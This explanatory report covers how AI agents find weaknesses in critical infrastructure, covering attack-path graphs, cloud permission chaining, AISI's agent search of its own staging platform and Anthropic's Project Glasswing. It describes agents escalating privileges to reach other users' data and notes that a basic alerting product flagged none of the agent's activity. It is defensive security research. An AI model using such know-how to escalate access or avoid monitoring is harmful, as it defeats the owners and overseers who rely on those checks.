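# How AI systems find weaknesses in critical infrastructure: cloud platforms, code repositories and industrial control systems

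## Weaknesses, attack paths and the AI agents that look for them

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would harm many people, such as power, water, health care and communications, together with the computing they rely on. All of these systems have weaknesses, meaning anything an intruder could use, such as a programming error, a careless setting or a machine needlessly reachable from the internet. Specialists have looked for weaknesses by hand and with dedicated programs for decades. Since about 2023 they have also used large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can read program code and configuration files as well as ordinary prose. A model with tools to run programs and inspect the results can often find where a system allows unauthorized access.

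Most of the facts found in a search for weaknesses are unremarkable on their own. The danger comes from an attack path, a chain of individually possible steps that leads from a starting point to something the owner wants to protect. For example, an employee can log in to a server, the server stores the password of another account, and that account can change a third machine.

### Three systems and the links between them

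On a cloud platform, an organisation rents computing from a provider. Rules for identity and access management (IAM) determine which user or program may do what on it. Administrators often attach permissions to a role rather than a person, and anyone allowed to take on the role gets its permissions. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives a simple example: a user, Alice, can take on a developer role that can open a certain storage area, so she can reach the storage even though nobody gave her access directly. If one role can take on another, a person with very few permissions can gain more through several such steps.

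A code repository stores a program's source code and its history. An automated build pipeline turns that code into released software. The pipeline fetches the program's dependencies (other people's software that the program needs to work), assembles and tests the result, and often installs it directly on a cloud platform. To install it, the pipeline needs credentials that let it change what runs on the platform, so anyone who can alter the code or the pipeline may be able to alter the platform too.

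Operational technology (OT) runs physical processes, unlike office information technology (IT). *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the standard American reference, includes building automation, transport systems and industrial control systems (ICS) in the term. An ICS measures and controls a plant or network, much of it through programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and drive pumps, valves and breakers. A wrong instruction in a PLC can damage equipment or injure people.

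Industrial plants used to be isolated from other networks. Robert M. Lee, who heads the industrial security company Dragos, says in the World Economic Forum's *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that they became connected within the past 30 years. Owners wanted remote monitoring, maintenance forecasts and support from equipment makers. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, an opinion piece from Idaho National Laboratory, Steffenson attributes the change to efficiency and argues that owners knew connecting their plants made them less secure but put off dealing with it. Many of the connected systems are older than this problem, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) notes that their designers focused on safety and reliability, not cyber security.

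Stouffer and colleagues recommend separating the office and plant networks with a buffer zone and firewalls, so that no traffic passes directly between them. They also recommend separate accounts for plant staff, so that a stolen office password gives no access to the plant network. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies in January 2026, advises that every connection should start from inside the plant. It also advises that outside technicians connect to a broker, an intermediary that relays and records the session, so that plant equipment is never exposed directly to the internet.

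If an owner has skipped these measures, the office network gives attackers a route to the plant. The intrusion at the Monterrey water utility in Mexico went in that direction. A longer route can cross all three systems. An attacker might start with a developer's stolen account, then move through the build pipeline and the cloud platform to a remote-support server that connects to the controllers. The account, pipeline, cloud platform and server may each be managed by a different team, so it's possible that no team has seen the whole route.

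### Vulnerabilities, misconfigurations and exposure

Suppose two engineers operate a pumping station through a web page. If an error in the page's software lets a visitor skip the password check, the page has a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the designers meant to forbid. If the software works as intended but an administrator has set it to admit the company's entire staff, when only the two engineers need access, the fault is a misconfiguration. If the software and the list of users are both right, but anyone on the internet can reach the page even though both engineers work on site, the fault is needless exposure. NCSC defines exposure by where a device sits in the wider system and how accessible it is from outside or neighbouring networks. The more devices sit at the network's edge, the larger the attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider, or a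 user with few rights, can interact with the system.

Usage varies, and Stouffer and colleagues count configuration faults as vulnerabilities. Distinguishing vulnerabilities from misconfigurations is still useful because they are fixed differently. Fixing a vulnerability usually requires a patch from the software's maker, which the owner must then test and install. The owner can correct a misconfiguration the same day if someone notices it, but the maker won't send out a warning because the mistake exists in only one organisation.

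Exposure matters most in industrial plants, where flaws may never be fixed. Equipment stays in service for so long that makers stop supporting it, and some owners leave known flaws in place because they cannot halt production to install an update. NCSC wants owners to treat such equipment as untrusted and keep it away from direct outside connections. Steffenson similarly argues that networks still need active defence, but that functions that must not fail should not depend entirely on continually keeping intruders out, so engineers should also limit what an intruder can reach. That requires knowing what is reachable, and NCSC warns that even the edge of a plant network can be hard to find, since an unsecured radio link may not appear on any diagram.

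### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes the loop: the agent observes the current state, selects an action, executes it with a tool, and reasons about the result to decide what to do next. It may repeat these steps many times before giving an answer. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools, the instructions and a memory of what the agent has already examined and which guesses failed.

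In a review of cloud permissions, the agent might list the accounts, pick one, and read the rules attached to it. If one rule mentions a role, the agent looks up the role. It finds that the role is allowed to start programs under a different identity, so it looks up that identity next. If the platform refuses a request, the agent records the refusal in its memory and tries another branch. Long searches produce more text than a model can take in at once. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, therefore ran its own tests with a tool that compacts the history, and found that recent models made productive use of the extra room.

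This suits the search for weaknesses well, partly because the search requires so much reading. According to Nie and colleagues, a security analyst has to combine source code, configurations, logs, vulnerability reports, network services and policies written for humans. Few people can read all of these fluently, and those who can get tired. Models have also learned from a great deal of public technical documentation in training, so an obscure setting in a vendor's product is less likely to stop them than to stop a generalist engineer.

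The other part is feedback. An attempt to open a file either succeeds or fails, and the agent learns which within seconds. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that longer runs help most where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, mathematics and security. But every model stopped improving within its usual budget on a set of health-care questions. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks in AISI's narrow security suite only after the budget had reached ten million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A test that stops early will miss those successes, so an agent's failure to break in within ten minutes doesn't show that a system is safe.

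Progress has been quick. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a cyber range, a simulated network for measuring attacks, with a 32-step intrusion that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. The simulated company had no active defenders and the agent started with a foothold inside the network, so the result shows how well the agent can find and follow attack paths more than whether it can get past an alert security team. The testing company Irregular has tested later models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model had a 63% success rate on the easy challenges in that set, up from 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

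### The attack path as a graph

Researchers describe attack paths with a directed graph, a set of points (nodes) joined by one-way arrows (edges). The nodes are accounts, machines, roles and other resources. An edge from *u* to *v* means that whoever controls *u* can gain access to *v*. If *s* is the place where an intruder starts, the exposure from *s* is the set

R(*s*) = { *v* : some chain of edges leads from *s* to *v* }.

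A small invented company has six nodes:

- A, a contractor's account
- B, a test server
- C, an account that compiles weekly reports
- D, a server that distributes software updates
- E, the billing database
- F, the gateway to the plant network

The contractor works on the test server, which gives the edge A→B. Someone once stored the reporting account's password on that server, which gives B→C. The update server installs software on the database and the gateway, which gives D→E and D→F. An intruder who steals the contractor's password can reach B and C. This is a nuisance, but the intruder can't reach the database or the plant.

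Then a manager asks for the weekly report to include the number of machines with current software, which is stored on the update server. The quickest way to get it is to make the reporting account an administrator on that server, which adds the edge C→D. Nobody has changed the contractor's rights, the database or the gateway, but R(A) has grown from {B, C} to {B, C, D, E, F}. Anyone with the contractor's password can now reach everything, including the way into the plant.

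The table shows the effect of removing each edge in turn, to help the company choose which single edge to remove. The last column allows the intruder to start at any node, not just A, and gives the number of the 30 ordered pairs of nodes that have a path from the first node to the second.

| Edge removed | Still reachable from A | Pairs with a path |
|---|---|---|
| none | B, C, D, E, F | 14 |
| A→B | nothing | 9 |
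| B→C | B | 6 |
| C→D | B, C | 5 |
| D→E | B, C, D, F | 10 |
| D→F | B, C, D, E | 10 |

Removing A→B protects most against a contractor's stolen password, but it also stops the contractor from working. Among the edges the company can spare, removing B→C protects best against that threat, covering four of the five nodes. B→C is an old lapse with no apparent connection to the new permission. If an intruder is equally likely to start anywhere, removing C→D is slightly better. The right repair depends on where the company expects an intrusion to start and which permissions people need for their jobs, neither of which an arrow diagram shows.

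A graph of six nodes can be drawn by hand, but one with 1,000 nodes has 999,000 ordered pairs. At one minute per pair, an administrator would need more than eight working years to check them all. Real organisations are far larger. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) describes such a graph for one organisation, built from eight and a half days of login records, with 351,919 nodes and about 4.5 million edges. Of 1,000 machines picked at random as starting points, 981 would have let an intruder go on to take over more than 1,000 others.

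Their program proposed permissions to withdraw, an administrator accepted or refused each one, and the program learned from the answers which kinds of change were acceptable. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours' work in all, only 41 of 1,000 sampled starting points still led to more than 1,000 machines. The administrator had accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, and the share refused is a fair measure of how often a permission that looks unnecessary is needed for someone's work.

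The problem persists. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) studies Active Directory, the Microsoft system most large companies use to manage accounts. It cites a finding that about 70% of users in surveyed networks have at least one path to the most powerful accounts and resources. Ngo attributes this to drift, as administrators grant too much access under pressure, old permissions remain after they are no longer needed, and powerful users log in to ordinary machines and leave credentials behind. A graph of these paths also becomes less accurate over time because logins change.

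A conventional program can search a finished attack graph in moments without a language model. Finding the graph's edges is harder, because many exist only as text, such as a script that contains a password or a rule whose effect depends on another rule in a different file. Agents can help find these edges, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that they are increasingly used to build attack graphs automatically. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* gives an example, in which models found a five-step path through the institute's own cloud platform.

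An agent that reports an attack path without showing how it was derived gives its user little to check. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) use a language model to help write the rules that connect evidence to possible steps. An ordinary logic program then derives the paths, so a person can audit each one. The method produced at least one graph that reached the goal in each of 54 practice exercises, but most of the paths were noise that someone has to sort through.

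### One graph for owner and intruder

Attackers can calculate R(*s*) in the same way as defenders, so the analysis is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can protect or harm. Dunagan and colleagues examined only one organisation in detail because the data was so sensitive. They called it "a map for how to compromise these machines". A program called BloodHound later made such maps of Active Directory easy to draw. Attackers had previously relied on experience and luck to reach the top accounts, according to *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022). Both attackers and administrators now use such graphs.

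Owners and intruders start with different knowledge of a network. In *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*, a 2015 post on Microsoft's *Defender Mindset* blog, the company's security specialist John Lambert complained that defenders keep lists of machines while attackers follow the connections between them. He also noted that owners can have full information about their network, whereas attackers must study it piece by piece. Agents reduce the work of that study. Even without agents, the owner's advantage was never automatic. Lee reports that state-backed and criminal groups have been identifying engineering workstations and stealing configuration files and alarm data to learn how plants work. An intruder with last week's configuration may know more about a plant than an owner with an outdated network diagram.

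An intruder needs only one path that works, while the owner has to find all the paths that matter and close them without stopping anyone's work. The owner's task is much larger, which is one reason why an AI agent that is cheap and can run continuously could help the owner more than the intruder. Whether it does depends on how fast the owner acts on the findings.

The remaining difference is permission, which is not part of the graph. A request to list everything a contractor's account can reach looks the same whether it comes from the company's auditor or from a thief who has the contractor's password. The people who build and run an agent therefore have to limit what it may access. Nie and colleagues found that the field's main gap is the lack of agents with firmly limited authority or a record of their actions that others can audit, although researchers have already built agents that can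 act.

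## The UK AI Security Institute's search of its own cloud platform

In July 2026 AISI had a range of advanced models search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Benchmarks and simulated networks only partly show what a model can do, and the institute wanted first-hand evidence from a defended system that its engineers had built for real use. The two-week search targeted a staging copy of the platform, where engineers try out changes before making them in the version that researchers use. The copy ran on Amazon's cloud, entirely separate from the real platform, and held no real data, so an agent that broke something would not disrupt anyone's research. Its defences matched the real ones exactly, so whatever the models found in the copy also applied to the original.

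The institute assumed an attacker who could already run commands on a developer's virtual machine with an ordinary researcher's rights. The attacker could be a dishonest employee or an outsider with a researcher's stolen credentials. The attacker's goals were to gain rights that researchers don't have, reach other researchers' data and steal more credentials. The exercise therefore tested how far someone could get from an ordinary account (the exposure R(*s*) of the graph model), not how well the platform keeps outsiders out.

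### Three ways of searching

Reading the source code took the least work to set up. Staff gave a commercial coding agent access to a private code repository and asked it to act as a security reviewer. AISI's engineers define the platform's infrastructure in Python with an Amazon toolkit, so anyone reading that code can see much of the configuration as well as the programs.

Staff also built an autonomous agent with Inspect, the institute's open-source software for testing models. The agent started in the staging copy with an ordinary researcher's access and had to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the approach that took the most work to set up, a security expert directed a coding agent interactively and approved each action before it ran. The expert investigated the best leads by hand while the model kept surveying the system.

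| Method | Work to set up | False alarms | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the source code | Least | Most | The largest number of reports rated "high" or "critical", many of them overstated |
| Autonomous agent in the staging copy | More | Fewer | A working five-step path to other users' data |
| Expert steers a model | Most | Fewer | The same path |

Code reading took the most human time, although it had looked like the method that would need the fewest resources. The models gave every issue a severity rating without being asked. When an engineer who knew the code reviewed the issues rated serious, many were less serious than the model had suggested or impossible to exploit in practice. Some were compromises that the designers had made on purpose. Others were real gaps that another part of the code already covered, but the model had not checked that part. In some cases staff had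 a second model filter the reports, but engineers still had to compare what remained with the code and the running system.

Only the most experienced engineers could do this sorting, and their time is the hardest to replace. AISI did not publish the number of reports or the hours spent on them, so the figures in this example are invented. If a model produces 150 alarming reports in an afternoon and a senior engineer spends half an hour on each, the review takes 75 hours, or about two working weeks for one person.

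An agent in a running system does part of this sorting itself. If the platform blocks a suspected route, nobody has to read a report about it, and if the agent opens a colleague's file, there is little doubt that the weakness is real. However, the agent can only find weaknesses on the routes it tries. A code reader may also notice a fault that is harmless today because of some other setting but would become dangerous if an administrator changed that setting. Some false alarms from code reading are therefore useful, though an organisation with two senior engineers doesn't have time to investigate them all.

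### Five steps to another user's data

The main finding was a misconfiguration in how the platform isolated its users from each other. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to gain extra rights, move to other users' workloads and read their data. The attack did not require those other users to click on anything or make a mistake. AISI credits the finding to both the autonomous agent and the expert steering a model. Its engineers could follow the path once they saw it, but found it unintuitive and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the misconfiguration.

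One model with strong cyber skills found the path using less than £150 of tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. Neither figure includes salaries, which must have come to far more over two weeks with three teams involved. The token price matters more for an intruder, who doesn't have to review false alarms, write up the results or repair anything. A £150 cost would not have stopped anyone who had a researcher's password and a capable model.

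The models also found other access control problems and weaknesses in the supply chain, meaning the outside software and build steps the platform relies on. Every model in the exercise found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones chained several flaws together to reach data they were not permitted to access.

It is hard to say how far these results apply to other organisations. AISI does not name the models, so a reader can't tell whether an intruder could have done the same with an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. The exercise covered only one platform, and few companies have staff who test models for a living, as the people searching this one do. There is also no count of what the models missed, because the flaws were not planted and nobody knew how many there were. Earlier reviews had missed the five-step path, a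 serious weakness, and the models may have missed others. AISI expects that larger token budgets would lead to more findings. It does not report giving a conventional scanner or an unaided human team the same two weeks, so we can't tell from the exercise how many of the findings were due to the models.

Models have improved since July. In December, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a hardened simulated company network on their own. The network's builders had planted no attack path, so the models had to find an unintended one. The institute plans to repeat the search of its own platform as models change, and a second search would probably find things the first one missed.

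### How harmless permissions combine

AISI's account leaves out the individual steps, but the way cloud platforms handle permissions makes such paths common. Older company networks relied heavily on firewalls and on keeping parts of the network separate. *SkyEye* (Nguyen, Ho and To, 2025) explains that on a cloud platform almost everything depends on IAM, including starting a machine, opening a storage area and managing a database. It gives the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One as an example. A misconfigured firewall let an intruder obtain the credentials of a role attached to a machine, and with them the records of about 106 million customers. The bank paid a fine of around $80 million.

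Working out what one user may do on Amazon's cloud is already laborious. The platform refuses every request unless some rule allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission. The permissions may come from rules attached to the user, from groups to which the user belongs, or from rules attached to the resource itself. The organisation can set ceilings on what a whole account may do, and administrators can set further ceilings for one user or one session. Leaving special cases aside, if G(*u*) is everything that some rule grants to user *u*, C(*u*) is everything the ceilings permit, and D(*u*) is everything that some rule denies, then the user's effective permissions are

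E(*u*) = (G(*u*) ∩ C(*u*)) − D(*u*).

This covers only what *u* can do while acting as *u*. With the roles that *u* can take on, directly or through other roles, the user's total reach is

T(*u*) = E(*u*) together with E(*v*) for every *v* in R(*u*).

A reviewer can check E for every user and role and find a good reason for each permission without working out T for anyone.

An invented example is a research platform with a service that runs computing jobs submitted by researchers. Every job runs under the service's own role, because jobs need to start machines and researchers aren't allowed to do that directly. The role can read the storage of every project, because jobs need input data and nobody wanted to maintain a separate role for each project. Each decision is defensible, but together they let any researcher submit a job that copies a colleague's data. The colleague's storage is absent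 from the researcher's own permissions but appears in T, because submitting a job amounts to borrowing the role. A separate role for each project would close the path but leave more roles to maintain.

Trust between accounts produces longer paths. Large organisations divide their work among several cloud accounts, partly to limit the damage if an intruder takes over one of them. But some tasks, such as installing software everywhere from one place, cross account boundaries, so organisations allow identities in one account to take on roles in another. If the payroll account trusts the software account, and the software account trusts a contractor's account, the contractor may be able to reach payroll even though the payroll team has never heard of the contractor. Nguyen and colleagues add that many roles are broader than they need to be because administrators use Amazon's ready-made rules,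 which are written to suit many customers. Some paths last only while a program runs, because they depend on temporary credentials.

Companies have used automatic permission checkers for years. Most compare settings with a list of known bad patterns, such as a rule that allows every action, an administrator who logs in without a second factor, or a credential that nobody has used for months. These checkers are cheap and give the same answer every time, so there is no reason to pay a language model to do their work. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, they often miss attacks that chain several steps together. Many also examine one identity at a time, so they miss attacks that need the combined permissions of two identities, which an intruder could carry out with two stolen passwords.

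A conventional program can also follow chains. SkyEye, for example, combines the information that several identities can access to map their permissions more completely. It outperformed six older tools, but in scenarios that its own developers devised. Such a program can't follow a kind of step that its programmers never described. In the invented example above, it would need a rule for that particular job service, whereas a language model could work out from the code that jobs run under a different identity. However, the model might be wrong, and a conventional program's answer is much easier to verify.

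### What the monitoring systems detected

Even a perfect calculation of T(*u*) does not show whether an intruder is using a path. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) measured how much information is missing from the permission rules alone. The study recorded 534 permission events in an Amazon research account. Most came in pairs with identical rules and surroundings, but one event took place amid normal activity and the other amid suspicious activity, such as after a series of errors or from an unfamiliar program. Three statistical models, none of them a language model, then estimated how urgently an analyst should look at each event.

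The model given only the permission rules missed the reference score by an average of 4.89 points, where scores ranged from about 5 to 54. Adding facts about the environment reduced the error to 4.53, and adding the activity logs reduced it to 1.27, a 74% reduction overall. The model with the logs scored the suspicious event higher than its harmless counterpart in 200 of 207 pairs. Without the logs, the input was identical for both events in a pair, so the model gave them the same score.

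These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the logs. The reference scores came from a formula rather than an analyst, and the formula took account of how unusual the login was and when the activity happened, so a model with access to the logs was bound to get closer to them. The gain was also smaller than 74% for someone working through a short list. Of the 25 events ranked highest, 20 were truly high-priority when the model used rules alone and 24 when it used everything. The study still makes a sound case for judging a permission change together with what happened around it, especially when a company has more changes each day than its analysts can read.

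AISI's own monitoring shows that a company's ability to detect an attack depends heavily on which activity it records. The staging copy had two alerting systems. The basic commercial one flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, even though the agent was trying to break out of its permissions. The more advanced one, which combined scans of the cloud environment with a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

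If a company has only the basic kind of product, a lack of alerts does not show that nobody is exploring its systems. An exercise like this one can test the alerts with little extra effort, since the same run that searches for misconfigurations also shows which alerts work. The advanced system detected the agent because of the agent's many failed attempts while exploring. An intruder who already knew the five steps would leave far fewer refusals in the logs and might go undetected. AISI does not report whether the five steps themselves set off an alert.

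Failed attempts to take on a role are therefore worth an alert, particularly when they come from an account that has never needed the role. Removing the path is better, because an alert only helps if someone is available to read it.

### Sorting real findings from false alarms

The false alarms in AISI's code review came mostly from missing context, and the same problem affects anyone who has to rank weaknesses in a cloud. Garg, Cheezum and colleagues (2026), in *JAF*, give the example of a flaw in an email program, which may not matter at all on a server with no human users because nobody opens email there. A flaw with the same severity rating in a program that accepts connections from the internet could be an emergency. Published severity scores for the same vulnerability often differ because the people who assign them assume different surroundings. Ranking a finding properly requires knowing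 what the affected software does, who can reach it, which permissions it has and what else protects it.

A common remedy is to have a second model, the judge, check the first model's reasoning against the evidence. The judge usually sees one finding at a time. Garg and colleagues, who work for the security company Averlon, have it review each finding alongside others from the same organisation. If one finding shows that a firewall blocks a certain part of the network, the judge can apply this to the others, so an engineer doesn't have to rediscover it for each one. That would help with the issues that AISI's engineers dismissed because another part of the code already dealt with them. But if the judge wrongly infers that the firewall blocks everything, it may play down many real weaknesses at once.

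The British government has tried several such arrangements on a larger scale. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used advanced models to search public code repositories. The centre, a partnership between NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. AISI's specialists also took part. The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. That figure can't be compared directly with the £150 for AISI's five-step path, because the findings range from critical flaws to issues that other protections already covered.

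One team passed each repository through six agents in turn, each of which read and challenged the previous agent's work, and a person then reviewed every line of the result. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a finding after establishing that a backup mechanism was in place, a check of the kind that AISI's code reader had failed to make. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave their output to a model as leads. The model read the source code behind each lead, tried to combine findings into attack paths, and then checked whether they were valid. A third department had already audited hundreds of its services and turned the lessons into reusable instructions for Anthropic's Claude, so that different people would review different repositories in the same way.

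The most striking find was in the build automation of a repository that supports a key government digital service. Text from an outsider could run as a program on the build machine and might have reached the credentials stored there. The platform's usual protection against strangers' contributions did not apply, because it covered proposed code changes and the text arrived by another route. Like AISI's path, the attack depended on several steps in a row.

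The Government Cyber Coordination Centre concluded that the choice of model matters less than how people use it, and that many models at or near the frontier are about equally good at scanning code. But in AISI's exercise, only the most capable models chained flaws together. These findings can both be right, because recognising suspicious code is a short task that many models can do, while following five steps through a running system takes persistence and the ability to recover from failed attempts. An organisation that mainly wants its code read could reasonably pick a cheaper model and spend the savings on reviewers.

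The sessions found 407 vulnerabilities, but how much they improved security is less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported that the government had "discovered and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities". The centre says only that the organisations fixed all the critical ones and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that by December the government had counted 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments. That total comes from two pilots, which probably include these sessions. The government has again fixed the critical findings, but it hasn't published how many of the 1,352 were critical.

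### Ten questions before starting

The NCSC anticipated the problem of unfixed findings in *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026), which it published on 11 May, before either study. AISI recommends the guidance to anyone who wants to repeat its exercise. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency advises organisations to ask first what they want to achieve and whether AI is the best way to do it. Finding vulnerabilities doesn't improve security by itself, and it can make security worse if there is no process for ranking and fixing them, because the staff who would have installed ordinary updates are busy with new reports.

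NCSC supports this with figures for 2025. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received an official identifier. The American cyber security agency CISA, which keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, tracked about 400 newly exploited ones. Only around 40 of these were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a fix existed. Attackers began exploiting the other 360 or so after a fix was available, so most organisations would gain more from installing existing updates promptly than from searching for unknown flaws. The catalogue misses attacks that nobody noticed, and cheap AI searches may raise the share of zero-days, but that share would have to rise a great deal to overturn the advice.

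Several of NCSC's questions concern the risks of the search itself. A model that reads private code may send it to an outside company, so NCSC asks how long the provider keeps the data and which country's laws apply where the model runs. The Coordination Centre avoided much of this by starting with code that was already public, though its next phase will include private code. NCSC also asks what permissions the model has, whether a sandbox (a closed-off environment) contains it, and whether it can touch live systems. AISI's staging copy addresses the last of these well, but is expensive for an organisation that doesn't already have one. Without a staging copy, the human-steered method is safer than an autonomous agent, because a person can stop a harmful action before it runs.

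NCSC recommends starting with the part of the attack surface that outsiders can reach, whereas AISI started from the inside. NCSC's order makes more sense for a hospital or water company with unpatched machines on the internet, because an intruder who can get in through an old flaw doesn't need a complicated route from a researcher's account. An organisation that has already secured its internet-facing systems and has hundreds of users on a shared platform has more to learn from AISI's approach. Either kind of organisation should expect to spend most of the money on people. NCSC believes that models speed up the work of skilled security staff but do not replace them. AISI's senior engineers would probably agree, having had to sort through reports that cost almost nothing to produce.

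## Project Glasswing: finding flaws in source code

AISI searched a platform that only its own researchers use. Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic started on 7 April 2026, uses the same kind of model to search widely used software, such as operating systems, web browsers and encryption libraries. A flaw in a shared library is present in every product built on it, so one repair can protect millions of machines if someone writes it and the owners install it. So far the models have found flaws much faster than people have repaired them. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws found and repaired in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. This lets outsiders measure the gap, though they disagree about its size.

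### How a model searches a code base

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's method. A large program can have thousands of files, many of which could not contain a serious flaw, so the model first scores each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain one. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and a file that interprets raw data from the internet or checks passwords may get a 5. The researchers then start many copies of the agent, working down from the highest scores. Each copy concentrates on a different file, because copies that all searched the whole program might report the same flaw hundreds of times.

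Each agent works in a container, a sandbox without internet access that holds the source code and a working copy of the program. Its instructions are essentially one paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that the program relies on the length stated in an incoming message without checking whether the message fits the space set aside for it. It then runs the program to test this. If the program handles the message properly, the agent drops or revises the hypothesis. It finishes by reporting either no flaw or a flaw with evidence that someone else can reproduce.

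Another agent then reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and important. This removes findings that are technically correct but would affect one user in a million. People then repeat the test, reassess the severity and write to the software's maintainers, who are often volunteers.

This method raises fewer false alarms than the code reading in AISI's exercise because the agent tests what it finds, while the model in that exercise only read. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space it should use. A standard tool detects such an error whenever it occurs, so the agent can't easily mistake a false alarm for a real flaw. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs of this kind that an earlier model had found, and all of them were real. Logic flaws, such as a rule that gives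 the wrong person access, are harder to check automatically.

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about a thousand runs, which together cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

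### Scanners and random-input testing

Programmers already had two kinds of automatic search. One is the pattern-matching scanner, which looks for known mistakes, such as a call to an unsafe function. Like the automatic permission checkers for cloud platforms, it can only find what someone has described. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Launches “Claude Code Security,” an AI Tool for Detecting and Remediating* (2026) relays Anthropic's argument that rule-based scanners often miss complex and severe flaws. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*, the company's commercial code reviewer instead traces how data moves through a program and how parts in different files affect each other. For example, one file might check that a user may open a document, while another lets the user swap in a different document after the check. Each file looks correct by itself, and a scanner may have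 no pattern to match.

The other method, fuzzing, feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every major video service uses, has been fuzzed heavily. Mythos Preview still found a 16-year-old flaw there, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The program used one number to mean "empty", but the same number could also occur as a real value if a video frame was cut into an extremely large number of pieces. Real videos never come close to that many, and random inputs are very unlikely to. Someone reading the code can see that the two meanings might conflict. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit, so the example is more useful for comparing the methods than for judging the danger to FFmpeg's users.

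Fuzzing is still worth doing, and the agents rely on the error detector that fuzzers use. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, which people worried would help attackers when they first came into large-scale use. Fuzzers did help attackers, but fuzzing became an essential part of defence. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders too, "eventually", after a transition that may be tumultuous.

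### The partners and the first month

Anthropic announced the project with eleven other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It gave them and more than 40 others access to the model, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits can be used to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay maintainers' wages.

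Anthropic reported on 22 May, in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the project's first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Most partners have not published detailed findings, partly because attackers could exploit the flaws before users update, so outsiders cannot check the total.

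On 2 June 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project. Most provide critical infrastructure, and the new group covers industries largely missing from the first, including power, water, health care and communications. Many are suppliers whose code other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people.

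The industrial security company Dragos also joined, to search its own products for flaws. Its technology chief, Lavender, points out in *Dragos Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing to Strengthen Security Across Critical Infrastructure* that developers have built and tested most AI searches on office IT. Dragos wants to learn how well the models handle the software that runs industrial plants.

### How many findings were real

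By May, Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were also high or critical.

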